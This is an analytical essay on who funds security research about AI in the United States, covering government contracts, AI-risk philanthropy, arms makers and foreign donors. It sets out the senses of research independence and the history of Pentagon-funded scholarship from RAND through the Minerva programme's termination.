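# Government demand, think-tank funding and the independence of security scholarship on AI

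## Who does security research on AI, who pays for it, and what independence means

Security scholarship is research on war, military power and threats to states. Its questions about artificial intelligence include which computer chips a rival country should be able to buy, how far commanders can rely on autonomous weapons, and whether a chatbot could help somebody make a pathogen. Legislators and ministries depend on outside experts for many of the answers because most of their offices lack the time and staff for original research. These experts work in universities, think tanks and research centres that serve a government sponsor, and nearly all of them need outside funding. People in defence and foreign policy have argued for decades about whether such funding affects the findings, and the argument now extends to AI, where some of the funders are new.

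### The institutions

University centres for security studies teach, train doctoral students and publish in academic journals. In the early 1970s the Ford Foundation paid for new centres at Harvard, Stanford and MIT and supported an existing programme at Cornell (Evangelista 2025, *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*). These centres have always had close ties to government. Harvard's and Stanford's each produced a US secretary of defence, and scholars such as the economist Thomas Schelling moved between their universities and RAND, the research organisation that grew up around the US Air Force.

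Think tanks produce policy research for officials, the press and the public, and are usually funded by grants, gifts and contracts. According to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington supplied more witnesses to the US House of Representatives over two recent Congresses than any other think tank. The Quincy Institute is itself a think tank, and it campaigns against what it regards as a militarised US foreign policy. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the smaller Center for a New American Security (CNAS) was founded in 2007, has 45 to 50 full-time staff and runs seven research programmes, including one on technology and national security. CNAS's founders, leaders and interns have held or gone on to posts at the Pentagon, the State Department, the White House and the CIA.

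Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is something between a university centre and a think tank. It supplies data and analysis on AI and does not advocate policies. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, its research agenda comes partly from gaps its staff see and partly from questions policymakers send in.

RAND began in 1946 as a project of the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit two years later. It operates four federally funded research centres, three for the Pentagon and one for the Department of Homeland Security. These centres are privately run bodies that work for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. There were 41 of them in February 2026, of which ten produced studies and advice while the rest ran laboratories or engineered large systems (Gallo, 2026, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*). Such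 a centre can see sensitive government and commercial data that an ordinary contractor cannot. In exchange, federal rules require it to work objectively and independently, disclose its activities fully to the sponsor, and stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, in which a researcher or institute stands to gain or lose by the conclusion it reaches.

RAND also publishes research from outside those four centres. Its Center on AI, Security, and Technology initiates much of its own research and pays for it with donations. Readers therefore can't tell from RAND's name alone who chose the question for an AI study or who paid for it, although RAND discloses the funder of the research it publishes.

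### The payers and the forms of payment

Five kinds of payer matter for AI: governments at home, AI-risk philanthropies, technology firms, arms makers and foreign governments.

The home government is the oldest funder, and its influence extends well beyond funding. Government demand includes what officials ask for, what they pay for, whom they grant access to and what they read. CSET relies on philanthropy but still takes questions from policymakers. Officials can also withdraw access without cutting funding. In July 2025 the Pentagon stopped its staff from taking part in think-tank events, days after it had pulled out of the Aspen Security Forum, a large annual gathering of security officials, according to Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025). Losing access hurts think tanks because they depend on policy relevance, the degree to which research answers questions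 that officials can act on. An institute that no official will meet has a hard time showing a donor that it is relevant.

AI-risk philanthropies are donors that fund work on severe or catastrophic risks from AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is the only donor in the top bracket of CSET's donor list, where it appears under its old name. Technology firms or their charitable arms (Google.org, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Scale AI) and the defence contractor Leidos are in lower brackets. Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin gave the most of any arms makers to the fifty American think tanks that the Quincy Institute tracked, and the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Qatar gave the most of any foreign governments.

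The categories overlap. A company that sells AI software to armies is both a technology firm and an arms maker, and the Quincy Institute added IBM and Palantir to its list of Pentagon contractors for roughly that reason. Some institutes refuse money from certain funders. RAND refuses it from firms whose main business is supplying the Pentagon, and the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank and membership body, refuses it from foreign governments. Ifri (2025), the French institute of international relations, suggested that the Trump administration's withdrawal from the established think tanks could leave them more dependent on foreign and private funders with their own agendas.

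The form of funding matters as much as its source. Under a contract, the payer orders a defined piece of work and can control it tightly. At the Pentagon's federally funded centres, the primary sponsor must approve all work before it goes on contract, Gallo notes. Think tanks do contract work too. In 2016 CNAS received $250,000 for a private report on what the United Arab Emirates would gain or lose by joining the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that restricts exports of missiles and drones. The head of CNAS sent the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and asked whether it was what he had in mind, according to reporting that the Quincy Institute cites.

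The Council on Foreign Relations' *Funding* defines a restricted grant as one that supports a particular purpose or project, and an unrestricted gift as one that the institute can spend on anything. The difference is who decides how the money is spent. CSIS's *Our Donors* lists both kinds, along with gifts to its endowment, which is capital that the institute invests to fund part of its spending from the returns. A lot of funding falls between restricted and unrestricted. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND a sum for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion within the broad area of emerging technologies. Matheny divided it between a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for research on China and a research fund, as Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records. Corporate membership is another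 in-between form. Firms that join the partnership programme at CNAS get invitations, access to its experts and the chance to take part in some research projects, even when their payment isn't tied to a project.

The last form is easy to overlook because no grant appears in the accounts. A government may keep paying the salary of an officer or official who spends a year at an institute as a seconded fellow. The only US government money the Council on Foreign Relations accepts covers part of the cost of up to six such fellows a year. In February 2026 the Pentagon ended nearly two dozen fellowship programmes for senior officers, and The Washington Times (2026) named CSIS, the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council among the think tanks that lost them. These think tanks lost free labour and colleagues who knew how the Pentagon worked.

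### Four meanings of independence

CNAS, CSET, RAND and the Council on Foreign Relations all describe their work as independent. The word has at least four meanings, and an institute can be independent in some of these senses but not others.

An institute is financially independent if no funder with a stake in its conclusions could do it serious harm by leaving. This independence comes in degrees. The Council on Foreign Relations funds 59 percent of its research programme's budget from its endowment, which no donor can withdraw next year. RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, but that number is less reassuring because one of them is the Pentagon.

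Institutional independence concerns who may stop or alter a report. A written rule can help protect it. CNAS accepts a contribution only on the condition, set out in a letter to the donor, that it keeps full control over anything the money pays for. Such rules still leave room for a funder to suggest changes. According to the Quincy Institute's brief, the Atlantic Council once let the Emirati ambassador comment on a draft report about US policy towards Iran, and the author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument. She decided which changes to accept, so her institutional independence held, though most readers would probably have liked to know about the exchange.

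Intellectual independence means following the evidence, even to conclusions that none of an analyst's funders will like. A letter to a donor cannot secure it, because analysts may soften their findings despite having complete editorial freedom, or report them candidly under a closely supervised contract. Outside review of the evidence and reasoning helps, but it mostly catches errors that are visible in the text.

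Statistical independence is the least familiar sense and the one that matters most to an official who is counting experts. It describes a relation between reports, so a single institute cannot have it alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, set out the idea for jurors. Write x for the truth of the matter and o₁ and o₂ for two people's opinions. The opinions are independent, given the truth, if

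Pr(o₂ | o₁, x) = Pr(o₂ | x).

Two opinions are independent if, once you know the truth, learning one doesn't help you predict the other. Independent opinions can still agree. Two competent jurors will often agree because both are tracking whether the defendant did it, and that kind of agreement makes a second opinion worth having. Independence fails when something besides the truth pushes both opinions the same way. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, sunshine makes every juror more lenient. One juror's vote to acquit an innocent defendant is then evidence that the next juror will acquit too, because it suggests that the sun is out, even if the jurors have never spoken to each other.

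An institute can be independent in the other three senses and still fail this one, as an invented case shows. A navy wants to know whether a rival's AI can find its submarines. The Northern Institute lives on its endowment, lets no outsider touch a draft, and employs analysts who are willing to publish bad news. It concludes that the submarines are in danger. A second institute with the same safeguards reaches the same conclusion. But both used the only existing sea-trial data, in which a faulty sensor made detection look easier than it is. If the submarines are in fact safe, the Northern Institute's error suggests that the data misled it, and so very probably misled the second institute too. Although both reports are honest, the second adds little evidence to the first.

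A funder can have the same effect as the faulty sensor. Suppose a donor supports both institutes because the people there were already worried about submarines. Nobody has pressured the researchers, but the two reports still share a cause unrelated to whether the submarines are safe.

### How money could reach the work

In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas draw on interviews with think-tank analysts and grant managers in the nuclear field to distinguish three channels of influence. These distinctions apply to AI with little adjustment.

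Censorship occurs when a donor or manager stops or alters a piece of work. For example, a chip maker might read a draft on export controls and have the chapter on its own sales removed. Self-censorship occurs when a researcher avoids a topic or softens a conclusion because of how they expect a donor or official to react. In the same example, the researcher would never write the chapter. Filtering happens earlier, when funders choose which questions, people and institutes to pay for, and it doesn't change anyone's mind. Egeland and Pelopidas consider filtering the most important of the three.

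Real cases can be hard to classify as filtering or self-censorship. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had taken money from the United Arab Emirates, a Saudi ally. After the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, it drafted a statement calling for consequences for Saudi Arabia, but after an internal email exchange the statement asked only for steps to "reassess" the relationship. The Quincy Institute treats this as filtering. If the Emirati money influenced the change at all, it looks more like self-censorship, since the same people weakened their own text. The staff may just have thought the milder wording wiser.

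In all three channels, influence on which questions researchers ask is different from influence on the answers they give. RAND acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its topics and questions, but maintains that evidence and data alone guide the research. Both statements can be true. RAND also uses gifts to study questions that are too big, too complex or too new for its clients, which widens its agenda but also gives donors some influence over it.

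Influence over which questions get studied can also do harm. A careful study of how the United States can keep its lead in AI chips doesn't help an official judge whether the lead is worth what it takes to keep, or whether an agreement with China would be better. If twenty institutes get money for the first topic and one gets money for the others, the reports as a whole will lean in one direction even if each is accurate. One of Egeland and Pelopidas's interviewees said, "If you can control which questions are asked, you also control the discourse". That goes a bit far, because an honest answer to a commissioned question can still embarrass whoever commissioned it. But readers can rarely see how a question was chosen, and the usual safeguards, such as editorial control and peer review, apply to the text rather than to that choice.

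### Rival explanations for the same pattern

What could we conclude if analysts at institutes that take money from AI-risk philanthropies warned about AI-made pathogens more often than other analysts do, or if analysts at institutes that take money from arms makers were more enthusiastic about autonomous drones?

Research may match its funders' views because the money changes what researchers say, through censorship or self-censorship, or because funders choose researchers who already agree with them. Responsible Statecraft (2021), the Quincy Institute's magazine, asked whether companies give to CNAS because they share its views or whether CNAS reflects its donors' views because they give. A CNAS spokesman replied that the centre takes no institutional positions and adheres rigorously to its policy on intellectual independence. That reply addresses whether donors can dictate a text, but not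 whether they chose CNAS for the views its staff already held, which would break no rule. Counts of donations cannot show which explanation is right either, and the Quincy Institute concedes that nothing in its own funding data implies causation.

A third possibility, which critics of think tanks tend to overlook, is that funders and researchers are both responding to a real problem. If AI does make it easier to build a pathogen, a philanthropist who worries about catastrophes would probably fund work on it, and competent biologists would probably worry about it too, whoever funds them.

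The three explanations predict different things. If funding changes conclusions, a researcher's conclusions should shift towards the funder's interests after a grant. If funders choose researchers who already agree with them, each researcher's views should predate the grant and outlast it, while people who hold those views become a larger share of the field. If the problem is real, people with no funding, or with funding from the opposite side, should reach the same conclusion as the evidence improves. More than one explanation can be true at once, since a donor may choose researchers who already agree and then make them cautious by funding them.

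The explanations also differ in how much expert agreement is worth to an official. Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition allows agreement that arises because the problem is real, since the truth is then what causes it. A donor's selection can produce agreement among sincere experts whether or not the problem is real. It is also hard to rule out a case that looks like the third explanation, in which the funder and the researchers were all alarmed by the same paper and the paper was wrong.

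## Government money and security scholarship since 1946

American officials paid for security scholarship for decades before they had questions about AI, and that history shows how a field changes when a funder arrives, changes priorities or leaves. Evangelista divides it into four periods: secret government funding from the Second World War into the 1960s, foundation money in the 1970s and 1980s, a decline after the Cold War, and a revival after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He treats them as ideal types, since each contains elements of the others. In the Stimson Center's *What the Last Century of Efforts to Bridge the Beltway/Ivory Tower Gap* (2023), the political scientist Michael Desch gives more weight to the level of threat than to who is paying. He argues that officials want social science during a war or when one looks likely, and that once the danger recedes, scholars return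 to questions of method that mostly interest other scholars.

Both men have a stake in this history. Desch directs a centre at the University of Notre Dame. According to Evangelista, the foundation of the libertarian industrialist Charles Koch paid to set it up. Evangelista teaches at Cornell, whose peace studies institute decided against asking for Koch money. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but few people who know this history well are uninvolved in it.

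### Secret money and the Air Force's think tank

In the first period the CIA and its wartime predecessor secretly paid for university research, and most of the money went to Princeton and Yale. In a secret 1951 memorandum, MIT's provost set out how a new Center for International Studies would work with the intelligence agencies, and argued for mobilising research on political warfare over the long term. Universities sometimes objected. In the same year Yale's president complained that his university's Center of International Studies was doing "policy-relevant" research. The Yale centre moved to Princeton with the Rockefeller Foundation's help, and many of the professors went too.

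RAND was open about its sponsor, although much of its work was secret. The Army Air Forces set up the project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company in 1946, and RAND later split from Douglas, partly because an aircraft maker had a conflict of interest in advising on which aircraft to buy. Money was only part of what attracted academics to RAND. At a RAND conference in 1947, Warren Weaver, one of its executives, told social scientists that officers used to put questions to civilians and then make their decisions behind a closed door. Now, he said, "they want us in the back room with them". But the Stimson Center essay quotes an internal State Department memo from 1951 that dismissed the academic contribution to a conference on development aid as "drivel".

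The missile gap allows a rough test of whether Air Force money shaped RAND's conclusions, because the Air Force's interest was clear and better evidence later settled the facts. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American officials feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The Air Force wanted more bombers and land-based missiles, so a high estimate of Soviet strength suited it. Its intelligence staff produced the highest figures in the government, and the Army and Navy produced the lowest. In the late 1950s, official forecasts reached hundreds of Soviet missiles within a few years. In September 1961, after American satellites had photographed Soviet territory, a National Intelligence Estimate (the agreed judgement of the US intelligence agencies) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, which meant that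 the United States was ahead.

RAND had no satellites or spies, so it relied largely on government intelligence for its picture of the Soviet threat. Its best-known contribution to alarm about that threat was "The Delicate Balance of Terror", a 1959 article by the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter. He argued that a surprise Soviet attack might destroy much of the American nuclear force on the ground, so the United States could not take deterrence for granted. This conclusion favoured spending on nuclear forces, and much of that money would go to the Air Force, which RAND depended on for funding.

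There is also a fair amount of evidence against influence. Earlier in the 1950s Wohlstetter and his colleagues had criticised the Air Force's existing plans, warning that its overseas bomber bases were dangerously exposed, and many officers resisted. The CIA had no missiles to buy, but it also overestimated the Soviet force. Soviet leaders were boasting about their missile production, and before the satellites nobody in Washington had good evidence to contradict them. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same budget, so a small Soviet force suited them, yet their low estimates came closest to the truth, which makes it hard to infer bias from interest.

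Any interpretation of the episode, including mine, would be hard to prove or disprove, because there was no second RAND with a different funder for comparison.

The archives can show who paid, which data the analysts had, and the order of events, but not what Wohlstetter would have written with Ford Foundation money. RAND's agreement with the Air Force about the size of the threat provided little independent confirmation, since both relied on much of the same intelligence.

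### Foundation money and its limits

By the late 1960s the secret arrangements were breaking down. In 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* exposed the CIA's covert funding of the National Student Association, and the Vietnam War turned many campuses against military research. Evans writes in *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again* that the Mansfield Amendments of 1969 and 1973 required Pentagon-funded basic research to have a direct or apparent relation to a military function. Much of that research moved to the National Science Foundation, whose budget did not grow to match.

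Private foundations also funded some security scholarship. McGeorge Bundy, who ran the Ford Foundation from 1966 to 1979, had been a Harvard dean and then President Kennedy's national security adviser. He and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty worried that the arms-control experts of the wartime generation would have no successors. In 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control. Harvard received $3 million of it and Cornell $400,000 over five years. The foundation made the grants on its own initiative and skipped most of its usual procedures. More than 400 research fellows worked at Harvard's centre over the next 25 years.

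This was large-scale filtering, benign in the sense that nobody told the fellows what to conclude. But Ford had decided that the country needed arms control specialists, and several hundred people built careers on that decision. Evangelista regards arms control as a conservative alternative to disarmament, because the treaties of the 1970s let both sides keep accumulating tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

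Foundations also funded people whom the government was unlikely to fund. The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago entered the field in 1984 and gave $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years, including Daniel Ellsberg, the former RAND analyst who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a boycott of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile defence system. By 1987 more than half the physicists in the top twenty American departments had pledged not to work on it.

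The MacArthur Foundation, which neither sells weapons nor answers to a government ministry, also set limits on what it would fund. In 2015 Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher asked it to fund the continuation of a project on abolishing nuclear weapons, which another foundation had first funded. The staff told them to change the focus from nuclear disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers". Evangelista is a colleague of Reppy's and gives her side of the story, but his account is unusually specific about what the funder asked for.

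After the Cold War, Ford turned to social justice and education at home, and MacArthur added migration and the environment to its security programme. Ford had earlier tried to protect peace studies at Cornell from donors losing interest. In 1978 it gave the university $500,000 towards a permanent endowment for the field, on condition that Cornell add $250,000 and pay a further $30,000 a year, rising over time. Cornell never made the annual payments, according to Evangelista, and later attempts to get administrators to acknowledge the obligation failed.

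Private funding returned after 2001, from donors with a wider range of political views. The Koch foundations spent about $25 million between 2015 and 2019 on university centres for international security, where many scholars wanted the United States to fight fewer wars. They and George Soros's foundation also helped start the Quincy Institute. Some funding was still kept secret. The conservative Smith Richardson Foundation paid for Evangelista's book on Russia's wars in Chechnya, and its programme officer asked him not to acknowledge the support.

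### Minerva, switched on and off

The government's own return to university social science came through the Minerva Research Initiative. Robert Gates, the defence secretary and a former university president, announced it in April 2008 with the words "we must again embrace eggheads and ideas". He thought that the United States had made too many mistakes because its officials had not tried to understand the countries they were dealing with. The Stimson Center essay lists the subjects on which he wanted more research:

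- the consequences of cultural and religious change
- the ideologies of terrorist groups
- China's military transformation
- the effects of environmental change on national security
- new theories of deterrence
- the dynamics of failing states

A scholar could reach almost any conclusion about these broad subjects. The list still reflects what worried the Pentagon in 2008, and it omits the question of whether the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were worth fighting.

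Academics objected to Minerva from the start. Anthropologists remembered what CIA money had done to their discipline during the Cold War, and other critics feared that the grants would distort what universities studied. Evangelista thinks they probably did. For most of its existence, Minerva spent $15 million to $20 million a year, a trivial amount for the Pentagon but a large one for social science. Some assistant professors had million-dollar budgets for a single project. Evangelista doesn't measure the distortion, however, and doing so would be hard because many of these scholars already studied war.

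Minerva money did not prevent findings unwelcome to the Pentagon. The political scientist Jason Lyall used declassified records of airstrikes in Afghanistan and Iraq to study their effects down to the village level. He found that insurgent attacks became more frequent and more lethal around bombed sites, and he presented the result to senior audiences in the United States and abroad.

According to Evans, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell who later lost his own Minerva grants, an under-secretary who did not believe in the social sciences nearly closed the Minerva programme in 2020. A National Academies review that year judged the research to be high quality and recommended better ways of getting it to the people who could use it. Minerva's managers then held its annual review next to the Pentagon, and its researchers joined working groups on subjects such as autonomous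 weapons. In August 2024 the Pentagon announced $46.8 million for 19 new projects. It closed the whole programme in March 2025, despite five years of efforts to make it more useful to officials.

The Department of Defense later released a list of the awards it had terminated. Nineteen of the larger grants, all from the 2024 fiscal year, total $46.8 million. The Pentagon therefore seems to have ended every project in the final round about seven months after announcing it. Of the more than 60 research grants on the list, six have titles directly about AI. A longer version of the list includes a seventh but not its amount.

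| University | Subject of the terminated project | Original award |
|---|---|---|
| Duke | Randomised trials on the impact of generative AI | $3.5 million |
| Massachusetts, Lowell | Research into AI futures and governance | $2.8 million |
| Utah State | China's ambitions to spread AI-enabled authoritarianism | $1.5 million |
| Massachusetts, Lowell | Moral injury and algorithmic decisions in national security | $1.4 million |
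| George Mason | The causes and consequences of AI infrastructures | $1.4 million |
| Utah, with the National Defense University | The ethics of AI design across cultures | $0.2 million |
| Massachusetts, Lowell | Development and testing of AI-driven performance enhancements | Not given |

The two versions give different titles for Duke's project. In the shorter one, it has the same title as a Lowell grant on moral injury, the lasting distress of having acted against one's conscience. This looks like a copying error. The sums are the original awards, which total roughly $10.8 million, and the universities had already spent some of the money.

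Evans describes one of his lost projects as a study of how predictions about AI, from utopian to dystopian, influence defence policy. According to the termination notice, the work no longer served "the program's goals or agency priorities". Few other funders have an obvious reason to support such a study. Technology firms and AI-risk philanthropies have their own predictions to defend, and research on how such predictions reach the Pentagon may well embarrass them.

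Officials explained the wider cuts by the subject of the research. Jauregui-Volpe reported in *Defense Department Announces More Than $360 Million in Grant Cancellations* that on 20 March 2025 the Pentagon announced it had cancelled more than $360 million in grants in diversity, climate change, social science, pandemic response and other areas. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, singled out a $9 million grant for "equitable" AI. "I need lethal machine learning models, not equitable machine learning models," he said. Yet the Minerva list also includes studies of deterrence in space, Russian influence operations and Chinese power in South-East Asia, which are conventional concerns for a defence ministry, so it is unlikely that officials searched the projects for unwelcome findings. They ended a kind of research that included the AI projects.

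The sudden end of Minerva funding is close to a natural experiment, because it removes the money and leaves the scholars in place. If the funding had been influencing their choice of topics, their work should drift away from the Pentagon's interests over the next few years. The result would still be hard to interpret, since the administration was cutting other research grants at the same time and some scholars will have moved to whatever subject still had a funder.

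### The breaks of 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon turned its attention from grants to its relationships with universities and think tanks. Hegseth's memorandum of 27 February, *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (Department of War, 2026), ended 93 fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions from the next academic year. (The administration uses "Department of War" for the Department of Defense.) Harvard lost the most fellowships, 21. Seven Washington think tanks lost 15 between them, including four at CSIS and two each at CNAS and the Council on Foreign Relations.

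The memorandum also lists 21 possible replacements, including Liberty University, Hillsdale College, the University of Michigan and three of the government's own centres. The criteria include intellectual freedom, few relationships with adversaries, and "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". Historians usually have to infer a patron's preference for agreeable experts from its choices, but here the department wrote it down. A university president who hopes to attract officers next year now has a reason to want the faculty to criticise the Pentagon less, even though intellectual freedom is also a criterion.

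The order affects AI research mostly through lost contact. Ma (2026), in *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools*, pointed out that Carnegie Mellon University, which lost five fellowships, hosts the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. Carrie Lee, who used to teach in the military's senior education system, told NOTUS in *Hegseth's Turn on Elite Universities Has Confused Service Members* that the department was cutting itself off from a major source of research just as it was embracing AI. The numbers are small, though, and officers can still read what these institutions publish.

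In August the Pentagon gave 30 universities two weeks to audit their partnerships with foreign institutions, most of them Chinese, and to end any the Pentagon would consider a problem. Universities that did not comply risked losing funding. The Pentagon did not name them, but an unnamed official said they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins (Hollingsworth 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*). The stated aim was to protect publicly funded research from theft. A month earlier the department had updated its list of foreign institutions of concern, which had grown to 130.

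Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The council had helped draw up the first version of the list, and she said most of its members had since moved away from research with the listed institutions. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that universities were cutting these ties by October. The security case for some of these breaks may be strong, but they could still leave American scholars of Chinese military AI with fewer Chinese colleagues to ask and more reliant on what their own government tells them.

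### Access as a separate lever

Officials can influence even researchers they don't fund, because they control access to classified material. Without a security clearance, a specialist in military AI usually cannot see a weapon's test results or the intelligence on a rival's programme. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory and had later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission cited his character and associations. Oppenheimer kept his post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton but lost his place in the government's discussions about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the US energy secretary vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

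Lyall's work on airstrikes shows how access to data can be both offered and withdrawn. After one presentation, a group of listeners told him that insurgents responded to bombing so predictably that his model could help the Air Force find them. They offered him more data, and more recent data, if he would run his analysis in near-real time to guide targeting, but he declined. Earlier, while he was negotiating for Air Force data, WikiLeaks had published secret documents about the wars. The Pentagon then barred its employees and grant recipients from using the material, or even reading the newspapers that had printed some of it. Lyall's authorisation to use declassified data was frozen for nearly a year, until the Air Force office that sponsored his grant intervened. The delay could have ended the project, even though nobody had objected to his findings.

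Access also brings obligations. People who have held clearances are generally bound by agreement to submit what they write on related subjects for government review before publishing it. The Supreme Court enforced such an agreement in 1980 against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not contend in court that the book contained classified information, but Snepp still had to give up his earnings from it. Reviewers are supposed to remove secrets and leave opinions alone. Even if they always do, an author who expects a long wait or an argument has a reason to leave out a sensitive passage, and readers will not know about the omission.

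Secrecy also makes shared errors harder to catch. Outsiders can't check a report against classified data, and the analysts cleared to do so probably work from the same files, as RAND and the Air Force largely did before 1961.

The newest restriction, an executive order that President Trump signed on 20 November 2026, limits what researchers may tell Congress. It requires all federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege, the doctrine that lets a president keep some internal deliberations confidential. Contractors that refuse could lose their contracts and become ineligible for new ones, according to Higham (2026) in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*.

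The order's phrase "all federal contractors" appears to cover RAND, which runs its federal centres under contract, and any other think tank that does contract work for an agency. The wording that Higham quotes does not single out research centres, though, and the political dispute behind the order is about companies and the investigations that Democrats plan for January. A university that holds only grants is probably outside the order, because a grant is not a contract. It is less clear whether the order covers studies that RAND pays for with donations. A committee's question about such a study would not concern work for the executive branch, unless it touched on what the analysts had discussed with officials. If the committee asked about a study of Chinese AI that the Pentagon had commissioned, RAND would have to tell the White House about the request, and officials could instruct it to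 withhold part of the answer.

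## Who funds AI security research today

When the Pentagon broke with think tanks in 2025 and 2026, they lost officers and access more than money, because nearly all federal funding for think tanks goes to RAND. The fullest count is the Quincy Institute's Think Tank Funding Tracker, which covers what fifty influential American think tanks reported receiving between 2019 and 2023. The US government gave them at least $1.49 billion, of which RAND received more than $1.4 billion, or about 94 percent. The other 49 shared roughly $90 million, with the largest amounts going to the Stimson Center, the Atlantic Council and the Aspen Institute.

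RAND's portion is about $280 million a year. This covers everything the government pays RAND to study, and the tracker doesn't show how much of it went to AI. The tracker's other totals don't separate out AI research either, so a gift for a conference on Ukraine would be counted together with a gift for a study of autonomous drones.

### Arms makers and foreign governments

The tracker counts the hundred largest defence companies and nine others as arms makers. These companies gave the fifty think tanks at least $34.7 million over the five years. Northrop Grumman gave the most, $5.6 million, which was more than twice as much as Lockheed Martin in second place. The Japanese firm Mitsubishi came third with $2.1 million. The Atlantic Council ($10.2 million), CNAS ($6.6 million) and CSIS ($4.1 million) received about 60 percent of the total, and all three publish on military AI.

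These sums are small for companies of that size, but they matter more to the recipients. CNAS received an average of about $1.3 million a year from arms makers, which might pay for half a dozen of its staff.

Foreign governments and the companies they own gave more, at least $110 million. About half of that went to three think tanks: the Atlantic Council ($20.8 million), the Brookings Institution ($17.1 million) and the German Marshall Fund ($16.1 million). The United Arab Emirates gave $16.7 million, the United Kingdom $15.5 million and Qatar $9.1 million. The two Gulf states have a particular interest in AI policy because both want American chips for their data centres and their state funds have bought stakes in American AI companies. A Washington report on chip exports can therefore affect them directly.

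### AI-risk philanthropy

Open Philanthropy gave one AI institute, CSET, $97 million between 2019 and 2021, when CSET had almost no other funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). That is almost as much as all those foreign governments gave to fifty think tanks, and nearly three times what the arms makers on the Quincy Institute's list gave the same think tanks over five years. The comparison is rough because the tracker's totals are minimums and CSET could spread its grants over later years. The tracker also excludes foundations, so anyone using it to find out who pays for AI research would miss the largest AI-risk philanthropy.

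RAND shows a different kind of dependence. The May 2025 gift that Jason Matheny divided among RAND's programmes was one of at least three that Open Philanthropy left to his discretion:

- Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million in 2024, which Matheny put into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund.
- The gift of May 2025 was also $2.5 million, according to Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants.
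- Open Philanthropy gave $6 million at some point between July 2024 and its change of name in November 2025. Matheny allocated it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

The three gifts total $11 million, about 4 percent of what the US government gives RAND in an average year. A funder of that size could not threaten RAND as a whole, but it could still have considerable influence on RAND's AI work, because gifts pay for research that no client has requested.

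Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the 2024 gift are mostly about Matheny himself. It wrote that it had been impressed by his earlier work at IARPA (the US intelligence agencies' research funder), at CSET and in the White House. Matheny was CSET's founding director, so Open Philanthropy was partly judging him on work it had paid for. Backing a person with a good record is normal and often sensible, but it is also a clear case of filtering, because a funder that already knows how someone thinks doesn't need to say anything about conclusions. An official who reads a CSET paper and a RAND paper on the same AI question should know that the two institutes have shared a funder and a leader.

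Open Philanthropy has also paid for work at CNAS and for the Horizon fellowships, which place technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It has given grants to CSIS and Brookings, though not always for work on AI.

The table sets the main records side by side. The yearly averages are simple divisions, and real payments were less even.

| Payer | Recipient | Recorded total | Years | Average per year |
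|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | RAND | $1.4 billion | 2019–2023 | $280 million |
| Open Philanthropy | CSET | $97 million | 2019–2021 | $32 million |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND | $11 million | 2024–2025 | $5.5 million |
| Foreign governments | Atlantic Council | $20.8 million | 2019–2023 | $4.2 million |
| Foreign governments | Brookings | $17.1 million | 2019–2023 | $3.4 million |
| Arms makers | Atlantic Council | $10.2 million | 2019–2023 | $2.0 million |
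| Arms makers | CNAS | $6.6 million | 2019–2023 | $1.3 million |
| Arms makers | CSIS | $4.1 million | 2019–2023 | $0.8 million |

Philanthropic funding has grown quickly since then. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, an increase of more than half over the previous year, according to its chief executive's March letter (Berger (2026), *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, so the couple's foundation provided roughly four-fifths. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026.

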